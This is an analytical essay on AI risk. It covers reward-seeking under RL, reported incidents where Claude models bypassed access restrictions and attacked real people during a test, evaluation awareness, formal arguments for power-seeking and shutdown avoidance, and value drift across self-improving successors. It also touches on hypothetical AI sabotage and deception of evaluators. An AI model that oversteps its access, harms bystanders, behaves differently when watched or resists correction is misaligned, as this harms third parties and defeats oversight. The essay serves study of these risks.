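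Selection can quickly make a habit common, even if the model did not start with the goal of getting high scores. As a simplified example, suppose that 1% of a model's attempts at a task include reasoning about what the grader will check. These attempts score slightly better, so each round of training multiplies the odds of such reasoning by 1.2. It will appear in about half of all attempts after 25 rounds, and in about 99% after 50.

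The forum post *Physics of RL* hypothesises that training on more varied RL tasks also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A model that practises on a million different tasks will seldom benefit from a trick that works on only one type of spreadsheet, but working out what the grader rewards will help with nearly all those tasks. In the post's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

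However, trying to do what the user really wants is also a general strategy, and it should spread for the same reason if graders reliably reward it. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what the user really wants. Helpfulness may also have a head start. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which RL mostly strengthens dispositions that are already common when training begins.

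So developers who want a well-behaved model can work on its character before RL and make the graders more accurate during RL. Accurate graders become harder to build as tasks get more difficult, because somebody has to be able to recognise a good result.

### Harm without malice

Some unintended behaviour has already affected people outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several actions by Claude models on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. One model submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Others bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic notified the agencies and said the cases it had found had minimal effects.

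In most of these cases, Claude worked around an obstacle to finish a task instead of stopping. None of this required Claude to wish anyone harm. It is a mild case of the indifference that MIRI describes.

A more serious incident took place in July, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and some earlier incidents partly to the company's security failures. It also identifies two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

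A model can have such a fault even if it understands morality. Language models are trained on a great deal of moral philosophy and far more ordinary moral argument, and they can usually explain why it is wrong to hurt a stranger for a test score, which is evidence that training teaches them about human values. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Dung's distinction between understanding morality and caring about it therefore applies to existing models, at least in some situations.

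Later models seem to behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, and that newer models behaved better. If better training explains the difference, developers can correct a serious fault in later models, which would be one of the best reasons for optimism about trained systems.

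### When the model suspects a test

According to XenoSpectrum, however, Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behaved better. The reason may be better training, or the models may have noticed that they were being tested.

In 96% of runs in one AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2, a later version of Mythos 5, considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of the situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, testers will see it misbehave in only 1.6% of them. Considering a possibility is much weaker than believing it, so the distortion in real tests is probably smaller. Still, testers can't tell from a low rate of misbehaviour alone whether a model is good or just suspects a test.

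Anthropic had the same problem with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the company's researchers concluded there was nothing malicious about behaving better under observation, since people do it too. This is a fair point about the model's motives, but it is less reassuring about how models will behave in future, because people will watch a smaller share of machines' work as machines do more of it.

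A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In the July incident and in the later simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour in simulations as important evidence of a fault, and not to excuse it because the model thought nobody could get hurt. This seems right, since a model that too readily believes its victims are part of a test is a danger to real people.

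Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences into training documents instead of each task's instructions, because models sometimes detect the test when a prompt states the preferences openly. One model chose the users' preference over that of the grader in the prompt because it predicted that the experiment's graders would reward this choice. It was still seeking reward, although its choice suggested otherwise.

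As a partial remedy, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose breaking what we want into many specific requirements, training a model on some of them and testing it on others. They prove how many test requirements are enough to estimate how much worse the model does on requirements it wasn't trained on. By their formula, about 3,500 test requirements, with ten examples of each, would be enough to estimate this gap to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. The result holds however complicated the model is. But it assumes that testers can draw requirements at random from everything we care about, which nobody knows how to do. The estimate would also be misleading if the model behaved differently in tests.

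AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) therefore concludes that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Still, most of what these models do is close to what their developers wanted, and the goals that training produces are not random. None of the models ended up with the goal of making paperclips, and their faults are familiar ones, such as cutting corners, pleasing whoever grades them and finding excuses.

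The third premise of the argument from goals was that the goals people build into AI systems may omit what people need. For current systems, it is more accurate to say that training instils a good deal of concern for people, along with a competing tendency to complete the task and satisfy the grader. That tendency does the most damage in work that people cannot check, because graders are most likely to reward the wrong thing there and developers are least likely to notice.

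## Why indifferent goals can still threaten people

Pursuing a goal that ignores people does not necessarily harm them. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might harm no one. The argument from goals therefore rests on its final premise, that a capable agent pursuing such a goal will take what people depend on. The usual support for this premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals.

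### Survival, technology and resources

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. Sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

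Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because the trouble from not doing it would interfere with almost everything else they want. In Bostrom's version, some things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

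Survival is the simplest example. A machine with a goal that extends into next year can usually do more towards that goal if it is still running then. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it places no value on its own existence. Software can copy itself, so the survival of any one copy may matter little as long as some copy keeps working towards the goal.

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. The agent still has to weigh this gain against the time and resources needed to develop the technology and learn to use it, and what counts as better depends on the agent's goals. Mechanised looms made cloth more efficiently, but handloom weavers had good reason to oppose them because the looms made their skills obsolete.

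People often accumulate wealth to impress other people. Bostrom thinks a machine without that motive could still keep accumulating resources, because with good enough technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose. Even a machine that only had to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that there really were 32, check again, and then build equipment for further checks. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the machine would continue as long as nothing else it could do was worth more to it.

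Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, connect this to human survival. The resources that are useful for almost any goal include the ones we live on. A superintelligence would also realise that we didn't want to lose them, which would make us an obstacle to its plans. We can set out the argument like this:

1. More land, energy and materials would help with almost any final goal.
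2. A capable agent acquires more of them whenever it expects to gain more than it loses.
3. People live on the same land, energy and materials.
4. An agent with an indifferent goal does not count harm to people as a loss.
5. People cannot make it costly enough for the agent to take these things.

Therefore a capable agent with an indifferent goal takes what people live on.

Institutions sometimes harm people while pursuing an unrelated goal. In 1965 Liverpool's council flooded the Welsh village of Capel Celyn to make a reservoir. It bore the villagers no ill will and would have been just as happy to flood an empty valley, but it wanted the water and they lived on the site.

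### A machine with an off switch

Suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and then choose between outcomes B, C and D. We know nothing about what it wants, except that it ranks the four outcomes without ties. A comes first in six of the 24 possible rankings, and in those cases the machine accepts shutdown. In the other eighteen it prefers to stay on. If every ranking is equally likely, three quarters of such machines will prefer to stay on, because staying on gives them more outcomes to choose from.

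Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove more general results of this kind. Their agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function R gives each state a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and a probability distribution D over reward functions,

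POWER<sub>D</sub>(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E<sub>R∼D</sub>[V<sup>∗</sup><sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V<sup>∗</sup><sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the greatest total reward the agent can get starting from s. We subtract R(s) because the agent cannot control where it already is, and then average over the possible reward functions (written E). The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step, which stays finite however long the agent goes on.

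In the shutdown example, suppose each outcome is a state the agent never leaves, with a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent gets A's reward, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it stays on, it can pick the best of three outcomes, so its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The first theorem is that states with more options tend to have more power. Let F(s) be the set of all the paths the agent could follow from s. (Strictly, its members record how often each path visits each state, with later visits discounted.) F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if we can turn every path in F(s′) into a path in F(s) by swapping the labels of some pairs of states. When it does, for every discount rate,

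POWER<sub>D</sub>(s, γ) ≥<sub>most</sub> POWER<sub>D</sub>(s′, γ).

Here, "most" means that for any distribution D, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states give s more power than s′ as give s′ more power than s.

The second theorem is that keeping options open tends to be the best thing to do. Let P<sub>D</sub>(s, a, γ) be the probability that action a is optimal in state s. Suppose that actions a and a′ lead to regions the agent cannot get into from s in any other way, and that the paths open to it after a contain a copy of those open to it after a′. Then

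P<sub>D</sub>(s, a, γ) ≥<sub>most</sub> P<sub>D</sub>(s, a′, γ).

In the shutdown example, whenever A has the highest reward, swapping A's reward with B's makes staying on the best choice. So the assignments that favour shutdown can never outnumber those that favour staying on. Swapping A's reward with C's or D's has the same effect, so the ratio here is three to one.

Turner and colleagues apply a related result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, whereas a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour dodging the ghost, even though most have nothing to do with the game's points. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise average reward would generally resist shutdown if they could. It is only a conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources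 at everyone else's expense.

They also show that the more powerful position isn't always the better one to seek. In a shopping trip with the same numbers as their example, a corner bakery sells two kinds of loaf, and a supermarket further away sells those two and a third. By their measure, the supermarket gives you more power (3/4 against 2/3). But if you are equally likely to prefer any of the three loaves, the bakery is the better choice two times out of three, because it sells the loaf you want and is nearer.

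Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they proved their theorems only for agents that always make the best possible choice, in finite environments the agents can fully observe. Real systems seldom meet either condition. They also point out that designers try to choose good reward functions, so we shouldn't treat a real machine's rewards as arbitrary.

### Tarsney's random agent

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks a similar question about agents that may not collect rewards at every step. Tarsney imagines a random agent, which maximises expected utility but whose utilities for the possible outcomes are chosen at random. The random choice must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any combination of utilities. It must also have zero probability of producing an agent that values every outcome equally, since such an agent would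 have no goals.

Each position the agent could be in makes a set of lotteries available to it. A lottery gives every outcome a probability, and L(X) is the set available in position X. Tarsney considers several ways in which X could give an agent more power than Y. The main three are these:

| Notion of power | X gives more power than Y if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | L(X) contains all of L(Y) and more | is more likely to choose X (strict convergence) |
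| Interiority | L(Y) lies wholly inside L(X), away from its boundary | chooses X with probability 1 (absolute convergence) |
| Permuted inclusion | L(X) contains all of L(Y) and more, once we relabel the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X as Y (weak convergence) |

Inclusion means that one set of options contains another, as a voucher for ten shops covers everything that a voucher for two of them does. An agent with the larger set can never do worse, but it does no better if its favourite option is in both sets. Interiority means that the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, so the agent can always get a little more of whatever it wants. Money, energy and computing power come closest to this. Survival fits inclusion fairly well if we assume that a machine left running could always get the same result as shutdown by doing nothing.

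Permuted inclusion compares how much choice the agent has, regardless of what it can choose. Suppose one raffle ticket gives you a 1/2 chance of a piano, a 1/3 chance of a bicycle and a 1/6 chance of a holiday. Alternatively, you can enter a second raffle and choose between two tickets:

| | Piano | Bicycle | Holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| First raffle | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second raffle, ticket 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
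| Second raffle, ticket 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the words "piano" and "bicycle", the first raffle's ticket becomes one of the two in the second, so the second raffle gives you more power in this sense. But anyone who prefers the piano will enter the first raffle, anyone who prefers the bicycle will enter the second, and a random agent is equally likely to do either. Tarsney shows that strict convergence returns if the relabelled lotteries lie wholly inside the larger set.

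Many positions cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome and gives the others a probability of 1/3 each. The boost raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gives the others 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please might assign a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. It expects 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost, so it takes the veto. An agent that is hard to please might assign 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. It expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost, so it takes the boost. Which choice is more likely depends on which sort of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that, because of cases like this, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will do.

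This matters because real choices nearly always close some possibilities while opening others. Someone who runs for president gives up a quiet private life, and in a world of many rivals the attempt is also risky. In such a world, convergence may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do.

Absolute power is different because an agent that could bring about any outcome for certain could have its favourite, whatever that was. It would therefore prefer this position to nearly any other and might take large risks to reach it. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney's results therefore predict more about a machine with a good chance of taking over than about one among many equals. This also makes the old dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky more significant, because if one project kept the gains from self-improvement to itself, its AI would be more likely to have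 such a chance.

Even then, one agent's power need not come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each happy to accept any topping another suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. One agent's power limits another's when they want different things and refuse to give way, as people surely would if their food and water were at stake.

### From useful to catastrophic

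Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people move too quickly between three claims.

1. Goal realisation: some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue these things.
3. Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

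Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, very few people who want money or influence want to rule the world.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that goal realisation depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds existing accounts of promotion inadequate.

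Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues' theorems fall well short of showing that agents would pursue their goals catastrophically. Turner and colleagues count an agent as seeking power if it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which might include saving the whales. The theorems also depend on how we describe the agent's options. Thorstad illustrates this by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave.

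We can add Dreamland to the shutdown example by replacing outcome A with ten harmless states, any of which the machine can retire to. Staying on still leads to B, C or D, so there are now thirteen outcomes. If all rankings are equally likely, a Dreamland state comes first in 10/13 of them, so about 77% of machines would choose to retire.

If defenders of the theorems accept this result, engineers can easily remove the danger by giving every machine a Dreamland. If they reply that a sensible agent would see the ten states as much the same, they give up the method of counting that made shutdown look unattractive, because we could then group B, C and D together as well. Suppose B, C and D are factories that make identical paperclips and differ only in the colour of their walls. An agent that does not care about wall colour has two outcomes to consider, so the three quarters become a half. This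 is another example of the general problem of measuring "most goals".

Thorstad also denies that we can tell how an agent will behave from what most reassignments of its values would favour. He would help an old lady across the road rather than rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

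These objections seriously weaken the theorems as predictions about real machines, but they weaken Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal argument less, because it doesn't rely on counting. Developers mostly build machines to do jobs, and a machine usually gets less of its job done when it is off. A delivery robot, for example, can't deliver anything while it is off. Useful goals are therefore more likely than arbitrary ones to give a machine a reason to keep running, although the strength of that reason depends on the job.

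### Gallow's weaker convergence

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a similar distinction to Thorstad's in *Instrumental Divergence*. Having a billion dollars would be useful to most of us, Gallow points out, but trying to get it may not be worth the time and the risk of failure. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for advanced technology or a hoard of resources, because pursuing them would delay the milk.

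Gallow considers a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires about how the world could go. In a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When Sia has more options, or faces a series of choices, Gallow finds that she tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, keep her present desires, and keep more choices open for later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better technology or more resources.

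The three-quarters figure in the shutdown example comes from the bias towards later choices. The machine has four possible plans, and three of them begin with staying on. If chance picked between B, C and D instead, the machine would, by Gallow's result, be just as likely to prefer shutdown as staying on.

A bias towards later choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose Sia can end a game safely now or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan is to stop straight away, while many involve playing at least one round. If Sia were equally likely to adopt any of these plans, she would probably pull the trigger.

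The biases can also be very weak. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to choose either. The biases can conflict too. An agent that seeks power early has more plans available later, but those plans may depend more on chance. In a comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

Sia's desires are much less orderly than those of any useful machine. She might care as much about whether she dances the Macarena on the way as about what she achieves. If desires are this scattered, hardly anything is useful for most of them. Steel, by contrast, is widely useful because people want many things that need a strong material, such as bridges, ships and saucepans. Gallow has shown that rationality alone does not produce strong convergence, so we also need to know something about the goals.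 The case for worry is strongest for goals that require a lot of material, extend far into the future and always leave the agent more to do.

### The argument from misalignment

Thorstad also considers an argument that starts from how machines are likely to turn out.

1. People will soon build and deploy many misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals that are undesirable from a human point of view.
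2. Misaligned agents would probably pursue some things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Therefore catastrophic goal pursuit is true of a wide range of agents.

Thorstad replies that the first premise is plausible only if misalignment can be slight. A machine that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow anyone. The second premise needs much worse misalignment to be plausible. One possibility is catastrophic underweighting, in which the agent cares far less than it should about people losing power. Another is rapid swamping, in which the agent does think this loss is bad but could achieve enough of its other goals to outweigh it.

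The known failures are much milder. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and explained why doing so would be wrong. He concludes that we can't assume a superintelligence would be more naive about instructions than a present-day chatbot.

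This is a good answer to stories in which the machine misunderstands us. It is weaker evidence of how a machine would act, since Mythos 5 often attacked people in simulations even though it could explain, when asked, that this would harm them. But attacking a few people's computers still falls far short of disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that defenders of the argument must explain why such faults would grow as machines became more capable.

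### How much concern is enough?

Rapid swamping suggests one explanation, which is that self-improvement can make an agent dangerous without changing its values. Suppose a machine would accept a loss of up to 1,000 units of output to avoid taking the farmland that people live on. At present the land would yield it only 10 extra units, so it leaves them alone. If better technology multiplies the yield by ten every year, the land will be worth 10,000 units after three years. The machine will then take it, although it cares about people as much as before.

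How well a machine's concern for people protects them depends on the form that concern takes. If the machine values our having good lives as much as a fixed number of paperclips, the paperclips will outweigh that concern once it can make enough of them. If it values our having good lives at a fixed fraction of its whole project, the weight it gives us grows with the project, which is why a very small fraction was enough to save our sunlight in the earlier example. A firm rule against taking people's land, however many paperclips that would yield, would also work, provided the machine didn't find a way round it.

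If a goal has a limit, even less concern for people is enough to protect them. Suppose a machine whose goal is to have 32 paperclips has counted them so often that the chance of a mistake is one in a billion. Counting them again can then be worth at most a billionth of what the machine gains by succeeding. If it places even slightly more value than that on people keeping a field, it will not take the field to build another paperclip counter.

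### When would trade or law restrain an indifferent agent?

An agent with no concern for people might still leave them alone if taking their property cost more than buying it. Suppose a machine wants a farm whose owner will sell for 60. It could seize the farm instead, but would face a penalty of 1,000 if caught. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected penalty is 100, so the machine buys the farm. If it becomes so capable that the chance falls to 1%, the expected penalty is 10, so it seizes the farm.

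Law therefore restrains an indifferent agent as long as somebody can enforce it. Bostrom, like Armstrong, expects such an agent to stop cooperating as soon as it would do better without us. Muehlhauser and Bostrom suggest that we might be no more able to negotiate with a superintelligence than chimpanzees are to negotiate with us.

The outlook is better if there are many machines of similar power, because each has its own property to protect and the others can punish it for theft. Bostrom acknowledges that such rivalry complicates the case for convergence in ways that nobody fully understands. He also notes that an agent could miss out on good deals if nobody trusted it. It might therefore change its final goals to value keeping its promises, and let others verify the change. The agent would then keep agreements that no longer benefited it.

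This would help people only if the agreements protected them. Machines could be completely honest with one another while dividing up our land. Liverpool's council flooded Capel Celyn legally, because Parliament had authorised the reservoir in 1957 even though most Welsh MPs opposed it.

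## Would good values survive repeated self-improvement?

Suppose the first very capable AI systems care about people, and so do the institutions that run them. These systems design successors, which design successors of their own. This good start will help people in the long run only if the values last. Value drift is change over time in what a society, or a line of successors, aims at.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

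Bostrom gives a reason to expect little drift. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it keeps them, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them, much as Dung's footballer wants to stay loyal to his team. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and it applies only to final goals. A convinced vegetarian, for example, would refuse a pill that made her love steak but would readily change her mind about where to buy lentils.

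Bostrom thinks that software would have even more reason to preserve its goals than to preserve itself. Programs can swap memories and download new skills, so after a few years a system's goals might be all it still had in common with the original. A friendly system would therefore try hard to build friendly successors, but an unfriendly one would have the same reason to resist our attempts to correct its goals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which a model designing its successor can either align it with the official specification, even if that means its own preferences disappear, or secretly pass on its own preferences and deceive the evaluators.

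Bostrom also lists four reasons why an agent might change its final goals on purpose. One is social signalling, as when an agent comes to value keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. Another is that others have preferences about its goals, just as a man might try to acquire his wife's passion for opera because she would like him to share it. An agent can also have preferences about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. Finally, a complicated goal takes up memory and processing time, so an agent may discard a part that will almost never affect a decision.

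If machines came to deal with people less often, they might delete rules about how to treat us to save storage space. Rules about how to treat patients are worth keeping in a machine that runs a hospital, but perhaps not in one that repairs satellites. If the satellite machine deletes them and later designs a machine to run hospitals, the new machine may never acquire them.

People readily let their values change, and Bostrom suggests that this is often because we don't know exactly what our values are. Someone who doesn't like children may still decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Perhaps she already wants to be a person who loves someone in that way. Goal-content integrity, the tendency to preserve one's current goals, would also be weaker in AI systems with goals as muddled as ours.

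### The AGI that stopped wanting only paperclips

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explores the signalling exception in detail, using the example of a paperclip maximiser that reaches human level and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. After the change, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips, even when it later becomes powerful enough to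 do so.

In most cases where an AGI would choose to change its utility function, three conditions hold. The AGI expects the change to be an improvement by its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and those others can see at least part of its new function. An AGI far more powerful than everyone else would not care how others treat it, so it would probably keep its original goal.

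Despite its title, the paper leaves most of the orthogonality thesis intact. The examples Miller and colleagues give count only against what they call the strong version, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in any environment. The weak version holds that each such combination is possible in some environment. A highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is therefore still possible, but it may change its goal if it has powerful neighbours.

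A series of sensible changes can also end in disaster. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. A powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. War would leave them with 10 million of each item, for a score of 10 million under their shared function. Surrender would mean 40 million thumbtacks and no paperclips, for a score of 20 million, so they surrender. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it judged each change to be an improvement at the time.

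Miller and colleagues suggest that it could have protected itself when it made the first change, by adding a rule against any later change that was worse by its original standard. But its partners need to trust the new goals, and they may worry that the old ones still have too much influence. They would also have to look for hidden code that would later restore the old goals.

This mechanism could help or harm people. As long as we can inspect machines and switch them off, it gives a badly designed machine a reason to become friendlier to us. If other machines become more powerful than we are, a friendly machine may have to please them instead.

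### Would an AI be afraid of its successor?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that AI systems would have the same reason to fear more capable AI as people do.

1. It is hard to align a more capable system, meaning to give it the goals its maker wants, and this is about as hard for an AI as for people.
2. A more capable system with different goals is a threat to its maker.
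3. An AI that can improve itself will probably understand this.

Therefore such an AI would have good reason not to improve itself until it had learned to align the result.

Salib argues that an AI may be unable to pass its goal on to its successor, because the goal a system learns may differ from the one its training rewards. Suppose developers reward a system for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal for its own sake. It trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but it is a failure by the first system's values. The first system can't copy its goal directly either, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that it doesn't know how to interpret.

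Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

Exact copies would at least begin with the same goals, but they would become rivals if each wanted to be the one that achieved them. Faster hardware is less risky, though Salib thinks even a much faster version of the same mind might develop new priorities.

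Salib expects AI systems to learn to recognise the danger of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and only later to align the result. Among humans, most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will pause at around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

Salib accepts that an AI that could verify its successor's goals would have no reason to pause its self-improvement. Its values would then last, whether good or bad. Salib points out that if alignment is easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon too. This is some comfort, but if alignment is the harder problem, an AI that had stopped improving itself could still solve it before we did.

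Rivals also weaken the argument. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20% chance that its successor will abandon its goals. If it has no competitors, it should wait. But if waiting means a 50% chance that a rival with other goals will overtake it, and improving itself would prevent this, it should improve itself. Salib hopes that AI systems could agree to stop more easily than people can, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to read one another's code. But to check one another's goals, they would have to read them out of a neural network, which is one of the problems they had stopped to solve. Human companies might also keep improving AI after the AI systems had stopped. Salib suggests that the AI systems could sabotage the companies' research, but few people would find that reassuring.

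Claude models already do much of the work of building their successors because Anthropic asks them to, which shows that self-improvement can go ahead without any machine wanting it. This doesn't refute Salib, whose argument is about agents that act to protect settled goals. The argument is perhaps most useful when applied to a friendly AI. If such a system doubted that its successor would care about people, its own concern for us would be a reason to stop and say so.

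### A 1% risk, repeated

Even a careful designer may sometimes fail to pass on its values. Suppose each generation passes on a value, such as concern for people, with probability 0.99, independently of what happened before. The probability that the value survives a hundred generations is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. If each generation passes it on with probability 0.999, the value has about a 90% chance of surviving a hundred generations, but only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand.

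Assuming independence may be too pessimistic. Perhaps the designers' method either works every time or fails the first time, and 0.99 is our confidence that it works. The value then has a 99% chance of lasting a hundred generations. Successors might also get better at preserving their values. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and halves each generation, the value has about a 98% chance of lasting forever.

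Correction makes an even greater difference. Suppose the risk is again a constant 1%, but inspectors examine every generation and have a one-in-ten chance of noticing and restoring a missing value, however long ago it disappeared. Let m be the long-run probability that the value is missing after an inspection. Then m = 0.9 × (m + 0.01 × (1 − m)), which gives m ≈ 0.08. The value is therefore present about 92% of the time, however many generations pass. Over a long enough period, even rather poor inspectors preserve the value better than excellent copying without inspection.

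The speed of self-improvement matters because restoring a lost value takes time. Suppose people always notice a missing value but need a year to restore it. A value lasts 100 generations on average, so if a generation lasts g years, the value is present for 100g/(100g + 1) of the time.

| Length of a generation | Generations that pass during a repair | Share of time the value is present |
|---|---|---|
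| 1 year | 1 | 99% |
| 1 month | 12 | 89% |
| 1 week | 52 | 66% |
| 1 day | 365 | 22% |

Each generation is as reliable in the last row as in the first. The only difference is that people have less time to fix what goes wrong.

These figures also depend on the flawed systems letting people repair them. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) warns that a model with bad goals might influence how developers train its successor, so that each round of training amplifies the fault. Inspectors can also miss a slow change. If each generation is 1% less cautious than the last, an inspector who compares only neighbouring generations will see little difference, but the hundredth successor will have about 37% of the original's caution. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring self-improving models, therefore compares every new version with the first.

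### Models that rewrite their own instructions

There is a little evidence about how real models behave when they can change themselves. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) let six language models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, tested its drafts in trial conversations and decided when to stop. In 54 runs, no model wrote a value favouring deception, power-seeking or harm into its prompt. For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs.

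The wording was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all the vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that it had included earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once cut its prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This version no longer mentions helping anyone, though a model may stay helpful without being told to.

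The models were also poor judges of their own progress. Stroganov had them compare answers produced under successive prompts without knowing which was which. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from the older prompt in eight comparisons and the newer in three, with no clear preference in seven. GPT-4o wrote a hundred successive prompts and usually claimed a great advance, but in a sample of twenty changes it could not reliably tell the answers apart. None of the models considered that a single trial conversation might mislead them. An agent that wants to keep its goals may still fail to, because it can't tell what a change has done.

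The experiment measured the content of the prompts, not how the models would behave when it mattered. More importantly, the underlying network stayed the same throughout, and its training probably pulled each new prompt back towards familiar values. A system that retrained itself would alter that source of stability.

### Hanson on values that have always changed

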